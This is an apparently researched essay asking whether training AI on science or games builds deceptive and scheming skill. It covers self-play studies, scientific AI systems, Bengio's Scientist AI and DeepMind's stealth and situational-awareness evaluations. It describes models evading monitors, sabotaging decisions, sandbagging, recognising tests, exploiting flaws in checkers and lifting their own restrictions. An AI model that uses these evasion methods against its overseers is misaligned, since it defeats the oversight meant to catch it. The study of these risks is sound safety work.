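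In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and their colleagues provided evidence against the idea that social competition produced general reasoning. They gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests were about space, quantities and causes, and others were about learning from people, communicating and understanding what someone was trying to do.

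| | Physical tests correct (%) | Social tests correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68 | 74 |
| Chimpanzees | 68 | 36 |
| Orangutans | 59 | 33 |

The chimpanzees reasoned about objects as well as the children did but scored half as well on the social tests. This suggests that a mind can be good at physical reasoning without being equally good at social reasoning. Critics object that the comparison was unfair because the experimenters were human, the children often had a parent with them, and many of the apes were behind bars. These differences could explain much of the social gap, but it's harder to see why they would leave the physical scores equal.

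In 2010, Herrmann and her colleagues also looked at which scores tended to go together. Physical and social ability largely formed one factor in the chimpanzees, separate from a spatial factor, but formed two factors in the children. So the two abilities may be more separate in humans, the only species that does science.

Human scientists may have gotten their social skills from evolution rather than from doing science, as Ngo's argument implies. Language models did not evolve that way, but they are trained on a great deal of text about people, and training on mathematics or science could help them use that text.

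### Three cards and an improving opponent

Experimenters can test in AI whether social competition produces general reasoning, while biologists have to infer it from skulls and field notes. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. The games were zero-sum, meaning one player's gain was the other's loss, and the model received a reward only at the end of each game.

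One of the games was Kuhn poker, which uses only a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each of the two players puts in one chip and receives one card, and nobody sees the third. The players can then bet one more chip. A player with the Jack always loses if the cards are compared, but by betting may persuade an opponent with the Queen to fold.

Suppose a player always bets with the King and bluffs with the Jack with probability *b*. An opponent with the Queen loses one chip by folding. By calling, the opponent wins two chips from a Jack and loses two to a King, for an average of

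2(*b* − 1) / (*b* + 1).

This equals −1 when *b* = 1/3. If the player bluffs less often than that, the opponent should always fold the Queen, and if they bluff more often, the opponent should always call. The player therefore does best by bluffing one time in three. Kuhn poker gives practice at a small part of deception, because a model can learn this bluffing rate by trial and error without representing what anyone believes, and both players know that bluffing is part of the game.

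The other two games were tic-tac-toe, in which nothing is hidden, and a negotiation in which players trade resources that they value differently. The main model was the small Qwen3-4B-Base. Liu and colleagues tested it on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics, and in games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model had never played one of these games, Truth and Deception. In it, one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions.

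| Games used in training | Average on benchmarks (%) | Wins at tic-tac-toe (%) | Wins at Kuhn poker (%) | Wins at Truth and Deception (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 49.6 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.3 | 56.6 | 24.4 | 79.9 |
| Kuhn poker | 43.4 | 31.0 | 48.5 | 81.6 |
| Negotiation | 40.0 | 27.7 | 16.8 | 82.8 |
| All three | 44.5 | 54.3 | 53.9 | 84.0 |

Training on games improved the benchmark average by up to 10.5 percentage points, although the games contained no benchmark problems. But tic-tac-toe alone, which involves no bluffing or hidden information, produced 7.3 of those points. Negotiation, the game most like ordinary social life, helped the least.

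The type of opponent mattered more than practice at bluffing. When the model practised Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent, it didn't improve on the benchmarks. Its win rate against one version of Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, apparently because it had found weaknesses to exploit, but its benchmark average was 33.4%. An opponent that keeps improving has no permanent weakness to exploit, which fits the idea of an evolutionary arms race.

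Models can also gain from games without a rival. The training in *Play to Generalize* (2025), which *SPIRAL* describes as single-agent, improved performance in mathematics too. For example, practice with rotating three-dimensional objects helped a model with questions about angles and lengths.

### Which habits carried over

To find out what the model had learned, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for patterns of reasoning in 290 games of Kuhn poker and 46,792 solutions to maths problems.

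| Pattern | Poker games (%) | Maths solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Working through the cases one by one | 72 | 71 |
| Calculating an expected value | 78 | 28 |
| Recognising a regularity | 35 | 45 |

They conclude that case-by-case analysis transferred almost perfectly and expected-value calculation only partly. The percentages alone can't show this, because they measure how often each pattern appeared late in training. Most maths problems don't involve probability, so a model that calculated an expected value whenever it was useful might do so in 28% of them. Case analysis is common in mathematics, so a model might use it often without ever having played poker. The benchmark scores are better evidence of transfer.

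Both patterns would help a deceiver, who has to consider what the target might check and whether a lie is worth the risk. But both are ways of calculating that don't require any understanding of people.

The game results come closer to showing transfer in the direction the overlap argument needs. After training on tic-tac-toe, which involves no lying, the model won 79.9% of its games of Truth and Deception, up from 49.6%. This gain isn't strong evidence for the argument, because the original model also played other games badly. It won 0.2% of its games of Pig, a simple dice game, while every trained version won more than 97%, so the original may have been breaking the rules or failing to answer in the required format. The ordinary instruction-trained version of the same model won 75.5% of its games of Truth and Deception without any of this training. Liu and colleagues also give only one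 win rate for each model, so we can't tell whether the trained model became better at deceiving or at detecting deception.

When the specialists played Truth and Deception against one another, the one trained on poker did worst, winning 45.4% of its games. The tic-tac-toe specialist won 48.7% and the negotiation specialist 55.8%. Practice at bluffing in poker apparently gave no advantage in verbal bluffing.

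Transfer between the training games was also lopsided. Learning poker raised the model's win rate at tic-tac-toe by 13.5 points, while learning tic-tac-toe raised its win rate at poker by only 2.9 points, which left it below the 31.3% that random moves achieved. The test used one small model and a single opponent, so the difference could be a quirk of these games. But we would expect this difference if a game with hidden cards teaches some general reasoning and a game without them teaches little about bluffing.

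### Later attempts

*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reran SPIRAL with its official code and got weaker results. The model improved on several benchmarks, including Minerva Math, where it rose from 24.3% to 42.3%. But it stayed at 10% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and fell from 50% to 45% on another, AMC-23. Across the eight benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, the average gain works out to about 4.4 points, compared with their 10.5.

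This is a partial replication, since the effect appeared but was less than half as large. The competition tests are so short that a few questions can change the score noticeably. Feng and colleagues were also presenting a rival method, so they had less reason than Liu and colleagues to get the best results from SPIRAL.

A model rewarded only for winning can learn things that apply only to the game, such as that a King beats a Queen in poker, which is useless in algebra. In their own method, Feng and colleagues addressed this by having GPT-4 judge how abstract the model's reasoning was and whether it developed from turn to turn. They used these judgements to adjust what the model learned from each game. With this change, the model scored 20% on the 2024 AIME and 60% on AMC-23. Their use of a judge suggests that competition alone may not reliably produce general reasoning.

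Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, separated the value of the games from the value of the reasoning that players do during them. They trained small models to imitate a larger one, Qwen3-32B, as it either played SPIRAL's three games or solved problems in logic, mathematics and spatial reasoning, with the same amount of training text for each. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 45.5% to 60.6% on 13 benchmarks after learning from the games and to 60.8% after learning from the problems. Another model, Mistral-Nemo, did not improve after learning from the games but rose from 43.1% to 53.7% after learning from the problems.

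When Li and colleagues then added self-play, it contributed 0.2 to 2.8 points in most cases. The models had already learned from a stronger player, so self-play had less room to help, and this result doesn't contradict SPIRAL's larger gain from self-play alone. But it does suggest that a model can learn much the same reasoning without competing. With the amount of training held fixed, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 also raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%.

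*MARO* (2026) is more encouraging for the social hypothesis. It reports that models trained in groups of interacting agents improved at mathematics, and that complex social settings helped more than simple ones. Complex settings may also require longer reasoning and more careful tracking of facts, so the gain may not come from social interaction itself. Social practice can also be cooperative. *MARSHAL* (2025) trains separate models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Comparing what each model learns could help separate the effects of competition and cooperation.

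### From mathematics to bluffing

All of these experiments train a model on games or social interaction and mostly test it on other tasks. To test the overlap argument, experimenters would have to train a model on mathematics or science and measure whether it had become better at deception.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examines more than 20 models that do well at mathematics and finds that only some are also better at other tasks. The training method seems to matter a great deal. Models that learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which they try problems and receive rewards for success, generally carried their gains into other subjects. Models that learned by imitating worked solutions often did not. So an AI that learns research by trial and error may be more likely to acquire wider skills than one that copies good papers, though those skills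 wouldn't necessarily include deceiving people.

Even direct training in social reasoning can fail to generalize. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that improved dramatically on the theory-of-mind tests it trained on but hardly at all on unfamiliar ones. The three-year-olds who learned about false beliefs did better, applying what they had learned to win a prize by lying. A larger model might also do better, but this result gives little reason to expect that training a small model on algebra would make it socially cunning.

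None of these experiments tested transfer from mathematics or science to bluffing, and if anyone else has done so, the result is not well known. Liu and colleagues came close when they trained a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 maths problems. They reported its scores on the eight benchmarks, which averaged 46.0%, but not on the games.

Having that model play Kuhn poker would be a simple first test, but the results would be easy to misread. A model that is good at mathematics could calculate that it should bluff one time in three, and so bluff well without understanding its opponent. Truth and Deception would be a better test, because the model would have to decide what to say to someone who was questioning it. Experimenters could first teach the rules and the answer format to the maths-trained model and an untrained copy, then score each only on the games in which it had to lie.

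## Scientific AI systems that do not model minds

A language model trained on mathematics is also trained on a lot of text about people, so it is hard to tell which part of its training makes it good at bluffing. Some scientific AI systems have learned nothing about people and have still contributed to major discoveries. They seem to be a counterexample to the overlap argument, whose first premise is that open-ended research requires modelling other people.

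### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2021, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

AlphaFold first searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. If the amino acid at position 85 is unusually small whenever the one at position 20 is unusually large, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at only one of them would have spoiled the fit.

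A neural network then uses two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of positions, to improve each other. It also checks that the pairs make geometric sense. (If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.) The last part of the network places each amino acid in three-dimensional space. AlphaFold repeats the process a few times to refine the shape and gives each position a confidence score from 0 to 100.

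AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without representing what anyone believes. In a 2020 contest, organisers tested it and other methods on proteins whose shapes experimenters had worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

### FunSearch

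FunSearch, which DeepMind published in 2023, contains a language model. One problem it worked on was to choose as many points as possible from a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, without choosing three in a line. Lines can wrap around the edges of the grid, so three points are in a line if their coordinates in each dimension add up to a multiple of 3.

In two dimensions, the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are allowed together. Adding (2,2) would break the rule, because

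(0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3).

In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and no computer could try every selection. FunSearch looks for a program that makes a good selection:

1. People write a program that adds points in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. They leave one function, which sets the priorities, for FunSearch to write.
2. FunSearch shows the language model two of the better functions so far and asks for an improved version.
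3. An automatic checker runs the new function and counts the points it managed to select. It discards functions that crash or take too long.
4. FunSearch stores the rest with their scores and returns to the second step. It keeps several separate populations of functions, and now and then replaces the worst populations with copies from the best ones, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

FunSearch found a set of 512 points, when the largest previously known set had 496. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), can rewrite whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

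The language model in FunSearch learned from human writing, so it may well be able to work out what a character in a story believes. Its task doesn't require this, because the checker only counts points. Cheating doesn't require it either, because a search that keeps whatever scores best will find flaws in a checker without representing the person who left them. When Terence Tao and other mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems in 2025, it sometimes exploited such flaws, including rounding errors.

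### What people still did

| Task | AlphaFold | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Biologists had worked on it for about 50 years | Mathematicians had studied it for decades |
| Building the checker | Experimenters measured the shapes that it trained on and that the contest used | The researchers wrote the scoring program and most of the program around the missing function |
| Judging importance | Biologists decide which shapes matter, for example to a new drug | Mathematicians decided that 16 extra points were interesting |
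| Persuading others | The researchers entered the contest and wrote the paper | The researchers wrote the paper, and anyone can check the 512 points |

Human scientists also divide up their work. A crystallographer may leave grant applications to a colleague, but she could write one if she had to. AlphaFold cannot choose a research problem, so the table describes gaps in its research ability as well as a division of labour.

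Most of these gaps have little to do with other minds. Writing a checker mainly requires understanding the problem, and so does deciding which protein to study next. Judging importance depends more on people, and persuasion depends on them most of all. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, relied on mathematicians' opinions to rank unsolved problems by significance (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

AlphaFold and FunSearch therefore show that a system can contribute to a discovery without modelling minds. They don't refute the overlap argument's first premise, because neither does open-ended research. But anyone who defends the premise this way has to say which of the research tasks these systems don't do require modelling other people. The best candidates are the tasks in which scientists deal with an audience.

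### The Erdős problems

General-purpose models can now do more of the work than FunSearch could. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest from 652 that were unsolved. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

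OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and Astra solved three more problems at a total cost of over $220,000. Writing proofs in Lean may have held the models back. An earlier OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in 18 pages, but the Lean version of the argument took 1.2 million lines.

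People again chose the problems and built the checker. The checker accepts a submission only if it proves or disproves the exact statement Epoch supplied, so persuasive writing doesn't help a model. The checker's developers also designed it to withstand attempts to cheat.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems by 29 October. OpenAI had solved many of those at once.

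### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

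About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof, though Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. The others have only ordinary written arguments, which mathematicians have to check by hand. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others. The company found the problems in its own audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

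A Lean proof can also be valid but prove the wrong statement. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed the Lean statements matched the original problems. Their concern was reasonable. In September, OpenAI had published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the solution's Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, but with a different argument from the paper's.

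People can also disagree about whether a proved statement is the one that matters. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists asked by OpenAI to assess the proof accepted it on 10 November. They checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof. Lean can't settle whether he is right, because that depends on what the people who set the problem wanted.

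The model may have posed some of its own problems, a task that people did for AlphaFold. Several mathematicians suggested this because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of what makes research open-ended. But OpenAI still judged which results were significant enough to publish, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes.

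### Unused or unnecessary

Many of the manuscripts are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician says he found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told *Scientific American* that he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him.

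A writer who had considered what these readers knew would have explained the proof better. But if Lean has accepted the proof and the formal statement matches the intended theorem, the theorem is true however badly the paper explains it. This is good evidence that finding a proof requires little or no modelling of other people.

The model's bad writing is weak evidence that it can't write well. It may have written badly because its instructions and training emphasised proofs. GPT-5, a much weaker model, could write papers that impressed reviewers when researchers told it to. The mathematical results mainly show that these models have skills that the mathematics did not require.

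If OpenAI's model turned out to be a good liar, it might have learned to lie well from human writing rather than from mathematics. The overlap argument's prediction would then be correct for this model, but for the wrong reason, and it would fail for a model trained on different data.

One such model already exists in DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024). This language model was trained from scratch on about 100 million computer-generated examples of geometry, with no human writing, so it had no data from which to learn that people have beliefs. When an ordinary deduction program gets stuck on a problem, the language model suggests an extra point or line, and the program tries again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, about as many as an average gold medallist would. Olympiad problems are very different from research, though, because someone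 has already chosen them and knows that each has a fairly short solution.

### A shallow prover and a deep one

In September 2021, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that it ruled out very little. He imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c where a + b = c. He thought there would be a plausible way to get the proof if the theorem were only slightly beyond human reach.

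The method would be to build a "shallow mind" that learned proof patterns by self-play. It would never understand mathematics as deeply as people do, but its wide memory and deep search might be enough. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this would work.

Ngo answered that he was thinking instead of an AI that understands mathematics more deeply than humans do, but perhaps understands only mathematics, or mathematics and some other sciences. This is a much stronger claim. Yudkowsky's prover can be safe because it is shallow, but Ngo's AI would have deep understanding, so its safety would have to come from its narrowness.

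AlphaGeometry looks a little like Yudkowsky's shallow prover, although it learned from generated examples instead of self-play. OpenAI's model is harder to classify. Its most striking result at the time was partial progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, and according to Leech and colleagues, the proof's stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. We can't tell from the theorem alone whether that took deep insight or came from remembering a vast literature and searching it thoroughly.

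Neither system tests Ngo's claim. AlphaGeometry is narrow, but nobody would say it understands mathematics more deeply than people do. OpenAI's model may come closer to deep understanding, but it isn't narrow. A fair test would need a model that was trained only on mathematics and could introduce new concepts that mathematicians found useful. Experimenters could then measure how much extra training it needed before it could mislead someone.

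Yudkowsky also denied that proving the ABC conjecture this way has much in common with helping to solve alignment. The 2026 results partly support him. A shallow prover can make millions of attempts because Lean rejects invalid proofs, but nobody has a comparable way to check the claim that an AI is safe.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks developers can build AI that has a deep understanding of the sciences but does not pursue goals. He and his colleagues propose such a system, which they call Scientist AI, in the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

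It would have two parts. One would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use the theories to answer questions. It would keep many theories at once and weight each by how probable it is:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory).

In the materials project, the pores left the AI with probabilities of 0.17 that the first result was a fluke, 0.62 that the powder was damp and 0.21 that the furnace was too cool. Suppose someone asks whether a batch made with dried powder will conduct well. If the chance of this is 0.05 under the first theory, 0.9 under the second and 0.1 under the third, the answer is

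0.17 × 0.05 + 0.62 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.1 ≈ 0.59.

A Scientist AI would only report the number. It wouldn't dry the powder or prefer that the project continue. Bengio and his colleagues want people to use it to understand the world, to suggest experiments, and as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

A Scientist AI would still model minds. It would treat a sentence in its training data as something a person wrote, to be explained rather than accepted as fact. If a technician's note says that the furnace reached the right temperature, the note may be true, the technician may not have looked, or the technician may have been covering up a mistake. To weigh these explanations, the system has to represent what people believe and want. Bengio has compared it to a psychologist who can understand and predict bad behaviour. The proposal therefore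 removes agency from the system but keeps knowledge about people. If it worked, a Scientist AI might contain a good deal of knowledge about how to deceive someone and have no goal that deception would serve.

One objection is that the separation would be easy to undo. A user could ask which of a hundred actions would be most likely to keep the project funded, take that action, and ask again. The user and the system would together form an agent, and the answers could include a plan for deceiving the supervisor. Bengio and his colleagues accept that people could misuse the system, so it would need safeguards on who can use it and what it may answer. The objection does not undermine the claim that the system itself has no goals.

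A more fundamental objection is that understanding may require agency. There are too many possible theories to consider them all, so a Scientist AI has to choose which theories to examine and which calculations to spend time on. Yudkowsky would probably say that this is a search for actions with good results, carried out inside the system instead of in a laboratory. Bengio could reply that training can reward this search only for matching the right probabilities, so changing the world would earn it no reward. Whether a powerful search would stay within those limits is an empirical question.

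Answers can also affect what they describe. If the system tells a supervisor that the project will probably fail, the supervisor may cancel it and make the prediction come true. A system rewarded for accurate predictions could learn to favour such answers. Bengio and his colleagues propose asking the system about an imaginary world in which its answer has no effect, and not rewarding it for what happens after someone reads the answer.

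Finally, a Scientist AI may be too slow. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents will outcompete systems that only give advice, because agents can act without waiting for people and can choose the experiences that teach them most. Gillen and Barnett's point that people slow the work down also applies here, but the delay might not matter much for uses like the guardrail.

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop the idea, with nearly $30 million from donors. He told *Fortune* in January 2026 that its work had made him much more optimistic about a technical solution to AI's dangers. One way to test whether a Scientist AI would be a good scientist would be to give the same six-week project to an ordinary agent and to a team of people who could use a Scientist AI only to answer questions. The team would probably take longer, and the delay would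 show how much a developer gives up by leaving the decisions to people.

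## Skills that deception needs and ordinary research does not train

A developer could avoid the delay of leaving the decisions to people if ordinary research agents lacked some skill that scheming requires. One missing skill can be enough to stop a deceiver, as the earlier calculation showed, even if what deception needs beyond research is only a small remainder, as in the overlap argument. Five skills are the main candidates.

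### Five candidates

| Skill | What it would do for an AI hiding the failed batches | What it would do for an honest AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing one's own situation | Show who could stop or retrain the AI, and what they can see | Help a little, for example by showing what the AI tends to forget |
| Recognising a test | Distinguish a real supervisor from a staged one | Almost nothing, since it would report the batches either way |
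| Underperforming believably | Make it look too weak a chemist to have noticed the failure | Nothing |
| Leaving no revealing record | Keep the batches out of every log and note | Harm, because the next experiment depends on the records |
| Acting in step with other copies | Get every copy to tell the same story without discussing it | Nothing, because honest copies can discuss it |

The first skill is situational awareness. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide it into knowing facts about language models and how people oversee them, applying those facts to one's current situation, and looking for new facts. An AI could know a lot about how companies monitor models and still not work out that its own supervisor receives a copy of the furnace log.

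A ceramics researcher has no obvious need for evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, but good researchers do notice when data look artificial. If 500 conductivity readings all end in an even digit, something is wrong with the instrument. In a simulated laboratory, the same alertness could reveal the simulation. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) quotes the model noticing that an email it had just sent was timestamped two hours later than the current time given in its instructions. The model guessed that this might be a "simulation artifact" and carried on without mentioning it.

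Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is believable only if one still appears to be doing one's best. Giving wrong answers is easy, but a strong chess player who wants to lose to a child without the child noticing has to make the mistakes a weaker player would make, and play at about the same level next week. Shi and colleagues treat sandbagging as a false claim about one's own abilities, and few of the benchmarks they surveyed cover such claims. Ordinary research doesn't reward sandbagging, because an AI that measures conductivity badly on purpose only gets worse data.

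Deception requires leaving no revealing record, and science trains the opposite habit. Researchers keep dated notes so that others can repeat their work, and the AI in the materials project needs its old furnace settings to find out why the new batches failed. The reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is also a record. It is unclear how well models can hide that reasoning, since OpenAI said in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that it couldn't yet tell whether a model that had stopped writing about its graders had also stopped thinking about them.

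The last skill matters when several copies of a model share the work. Suppose ten copies each write one part of the final report, and each independently has a 90% chance of leaving out the failed batches. The chance that all ten leave them out is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

What one copy of a model would do is good evidence of what the other copies would do, so copies are not independent. *AI Deception* raises the possibility, which it calls hypothetical, that identical models could coordinate by predicting one another. Carlsmith thinks coordination between AIs needs much more analysis than it has received. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't show whether models can coordinate without communicating, because the agents involved left each other messages. Copies doing ceramics research would also write to each other, so they would get no practice at coordinating without messages.

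### Tests of stealth

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues measured several of these skills in seven models, using five tests of stealth (getting around oversight) and eleven of situational awareness. The models usually had 50 attempts at each test. The researchers explicitly told the models to pursue a secret goal or break rules, so the results show the models' ability to do these things rather than their inclination to do them.

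In most of the stealth tests, an agent has an official job, a secret aim and an automatic monitor to avoid. In one, the agent advises a person choosing between job applicants.

| Test | Official job | Secret aim | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Write to-do lists from a user's email | Make the user miss a meeting and leave no evidence | 65 out of 100 | 76 out of 100 |
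| Decision sabotage | Help someone choose between applicants | Get the weaker one chosen without arousing suspicion | 45% | 32% |
| Strategic rule breaking | Resolve customer support tickets | Break rules when the gain outweighs the risk of a penalty | 49% of the maximum score | About the same |
| Classifier evasion | Send emails | Include forbidden information despite a fallible monitor that reads every email | 15.5% | 56% |
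| Oversight pattern | Send emails | Include forbidden information despite a perfect monitor that reads only some emails | 35% | About the same |

A model passed a test if it did better than the top half of the people who tried it. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two tests, decision sabotage and oversight pattern, and no other model passed more. The human figures are rough because the comparison groups were tiny, with five people in two of the tests.

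How Gemini passed the oversight test supports the overlap argument. People kept trying to make the forbidden information subtler, which could never work against a perfect monitor. In its successful attempts, Gemini responded to repeated failure by reconsidering its strategy and systematically testing how the monitor worked. This is close to the method Platt recommended to biologists, except that Gemini was studying an overseer.

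Decision sabotage rewards persuasion, which scientists also practise. The models mostly reframed true facts. The human saboteurs were more aggressive, and about 12% of their attempts failed because someone caught them lying. The models also answered faster, so the people they advised relied on them more. When the researchers slowed Gemini down, its rate of successful, unsuspected sabotage fell by 8 percentage points.

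Most models did very badly at covering their tracks, the test least like research. They usually found the email that explained the situation, but none of the four models whose steps the researchers broke down cleaned up the log. Most models also did no better at strategic rule breaking than a simple program that followed every rule, even though that test requires skills researchers need, namely keeping to a coherent plan over about 100 turns and learning along the way. Models might be better at the parts of stealth that resemble science, but that wouldn't explain their results on strategic rule breaking.

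### Tests of situational awareness

In the awareness tests, an agent works on a user's computer under a restriction that nobody has told it about. For example, it may have to write a long answer when its settings allow only short ones. To succeed, it has to notice the restriction, find the settings file and change it.

A model passed a test if it succeeded in more than 20% of its attempts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, passed three of the eleven tests, and four of the tests were never solved by any model. Models succeeded far more often when the researchers told them about the relevant settings, so the hard part was noticing the restriction.

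The three tests that models could pass required them to switch a disabled tool back on, find an earlier answer in their own logs, and gain access to a folder. An honest research agent might well need to do the first two. If the software restarted the agent midway through the materials project, reading its logs would be the sensible first step. The third is more worrying because the folder may be closed for a reason. A research agent that gets used to opening closed folders is learning about its restrictions in the way a schemer would want to.

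### If either skill is missing

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Phuong and colleagues use their tests in a safety case that a model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming. Let *H* stand for such harm, *S* for stealth as good as that of the top 5% of people, and *A* for basic situational awareness. They claim that severe harm requires both skills:

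*H* → (*S* and *A*).

If this is true, then a model that lacks either skill can't cause the harm:

(not *S* or not *A*) → not *H*.

So a developer only has to show that one of the skills is missing. The researchers accept the case if a model passes fewer than four of the five stealth tests or fewer than nine of the eleven awareness tests. They admit that these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but the 2025 models fell so far short of them that moderate changes would not have changed the result.

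The tests are meant to be easier than real scheming, so failing them is a reason to think a model is safe. Passing them doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but its developer then needs a different safety case, either that the developer's defences would stop a scheming model or that the model wouldn't scheme.

The conclusion depends on whether severe harm requires both skills. A schemer needs some situational awareness, but perhaps not much. The Hugging Face agents misunderstood the scorer they were trying to fool, and they still broke into a company. They weren't hiding a long-term aim, so they are not a counterexample, but they show how much an agent can do with a poor understanding of its situation.

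The argument for stealth is an analogy with employees. Companies review their employees' work and monitor their computers, and this has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. If developers watch AIs at least as closely, an AI should need to be about as skilled as those people to do the same.

Decision sabotage casts some doubt on this. In the transcripts, the models used no sophisticated strategies and made blatant mistakes, yet people often chose the wrong applicant. Phuong and colleagues concluded that influencing people under time pressure is surprisingly easy. The supervisor in the materials project, who reads one summary a week, might be easy to influence too. But one bad hire isn't a severe harm, and taking over a company would require getting past many checks, some run by people who aren't in a hurry.

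AIs also differ from employees in number. Suppose a clumsy model has a 1% chance of getting away with some act of sabotage. If 200 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

But about 198 copies would fail, and a company that caught an employee doing the same thing would sack them. The comparison with employees therefore holds only if developers react as strongly to the first copy they catch, and soon enough to stop the others. Phuong and colleagues accept that their estimate of how much stealth is needed could be wrong because of differences between AIs and people.

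The safety case relies on low scores, but a model that recognised the tests could score low on purpose. The researchers took no measures against this. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about avoiding sandbagging when people know which action would have demonstrated an ability, as they do in these tests. A model also needs some situational awareness before it can pretend to have none, so developers who test each new model have a good chance of seeing the scores rise before any model can fake them, unless the ability improves a great deal between one model and the next.

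### What has changed since

Little had changed by November 2025. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro the same eleven awareness tests, of which it solved three, and four of the stealth tests, of which it solved one. It did better than earlier Gemini models at reading logs and gaining access to folders, but much worse on the oversight pattern test. Outside testers found that it was better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research, but it didn't succeed consistently when the sabotage took many steps.

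Gemini 3 Pro also showed clear signs of recognising that some settings were artificial. In one test, its calculator gave wrong answers. The model considered repairing it, but reasoned that "in these environments" a strange tool might be intentional, and that it should keep using the tool. If it acted on this reasoning, recognising the artificial setting made it look less aware than it was. Google checked for sandbagging and found no examples.

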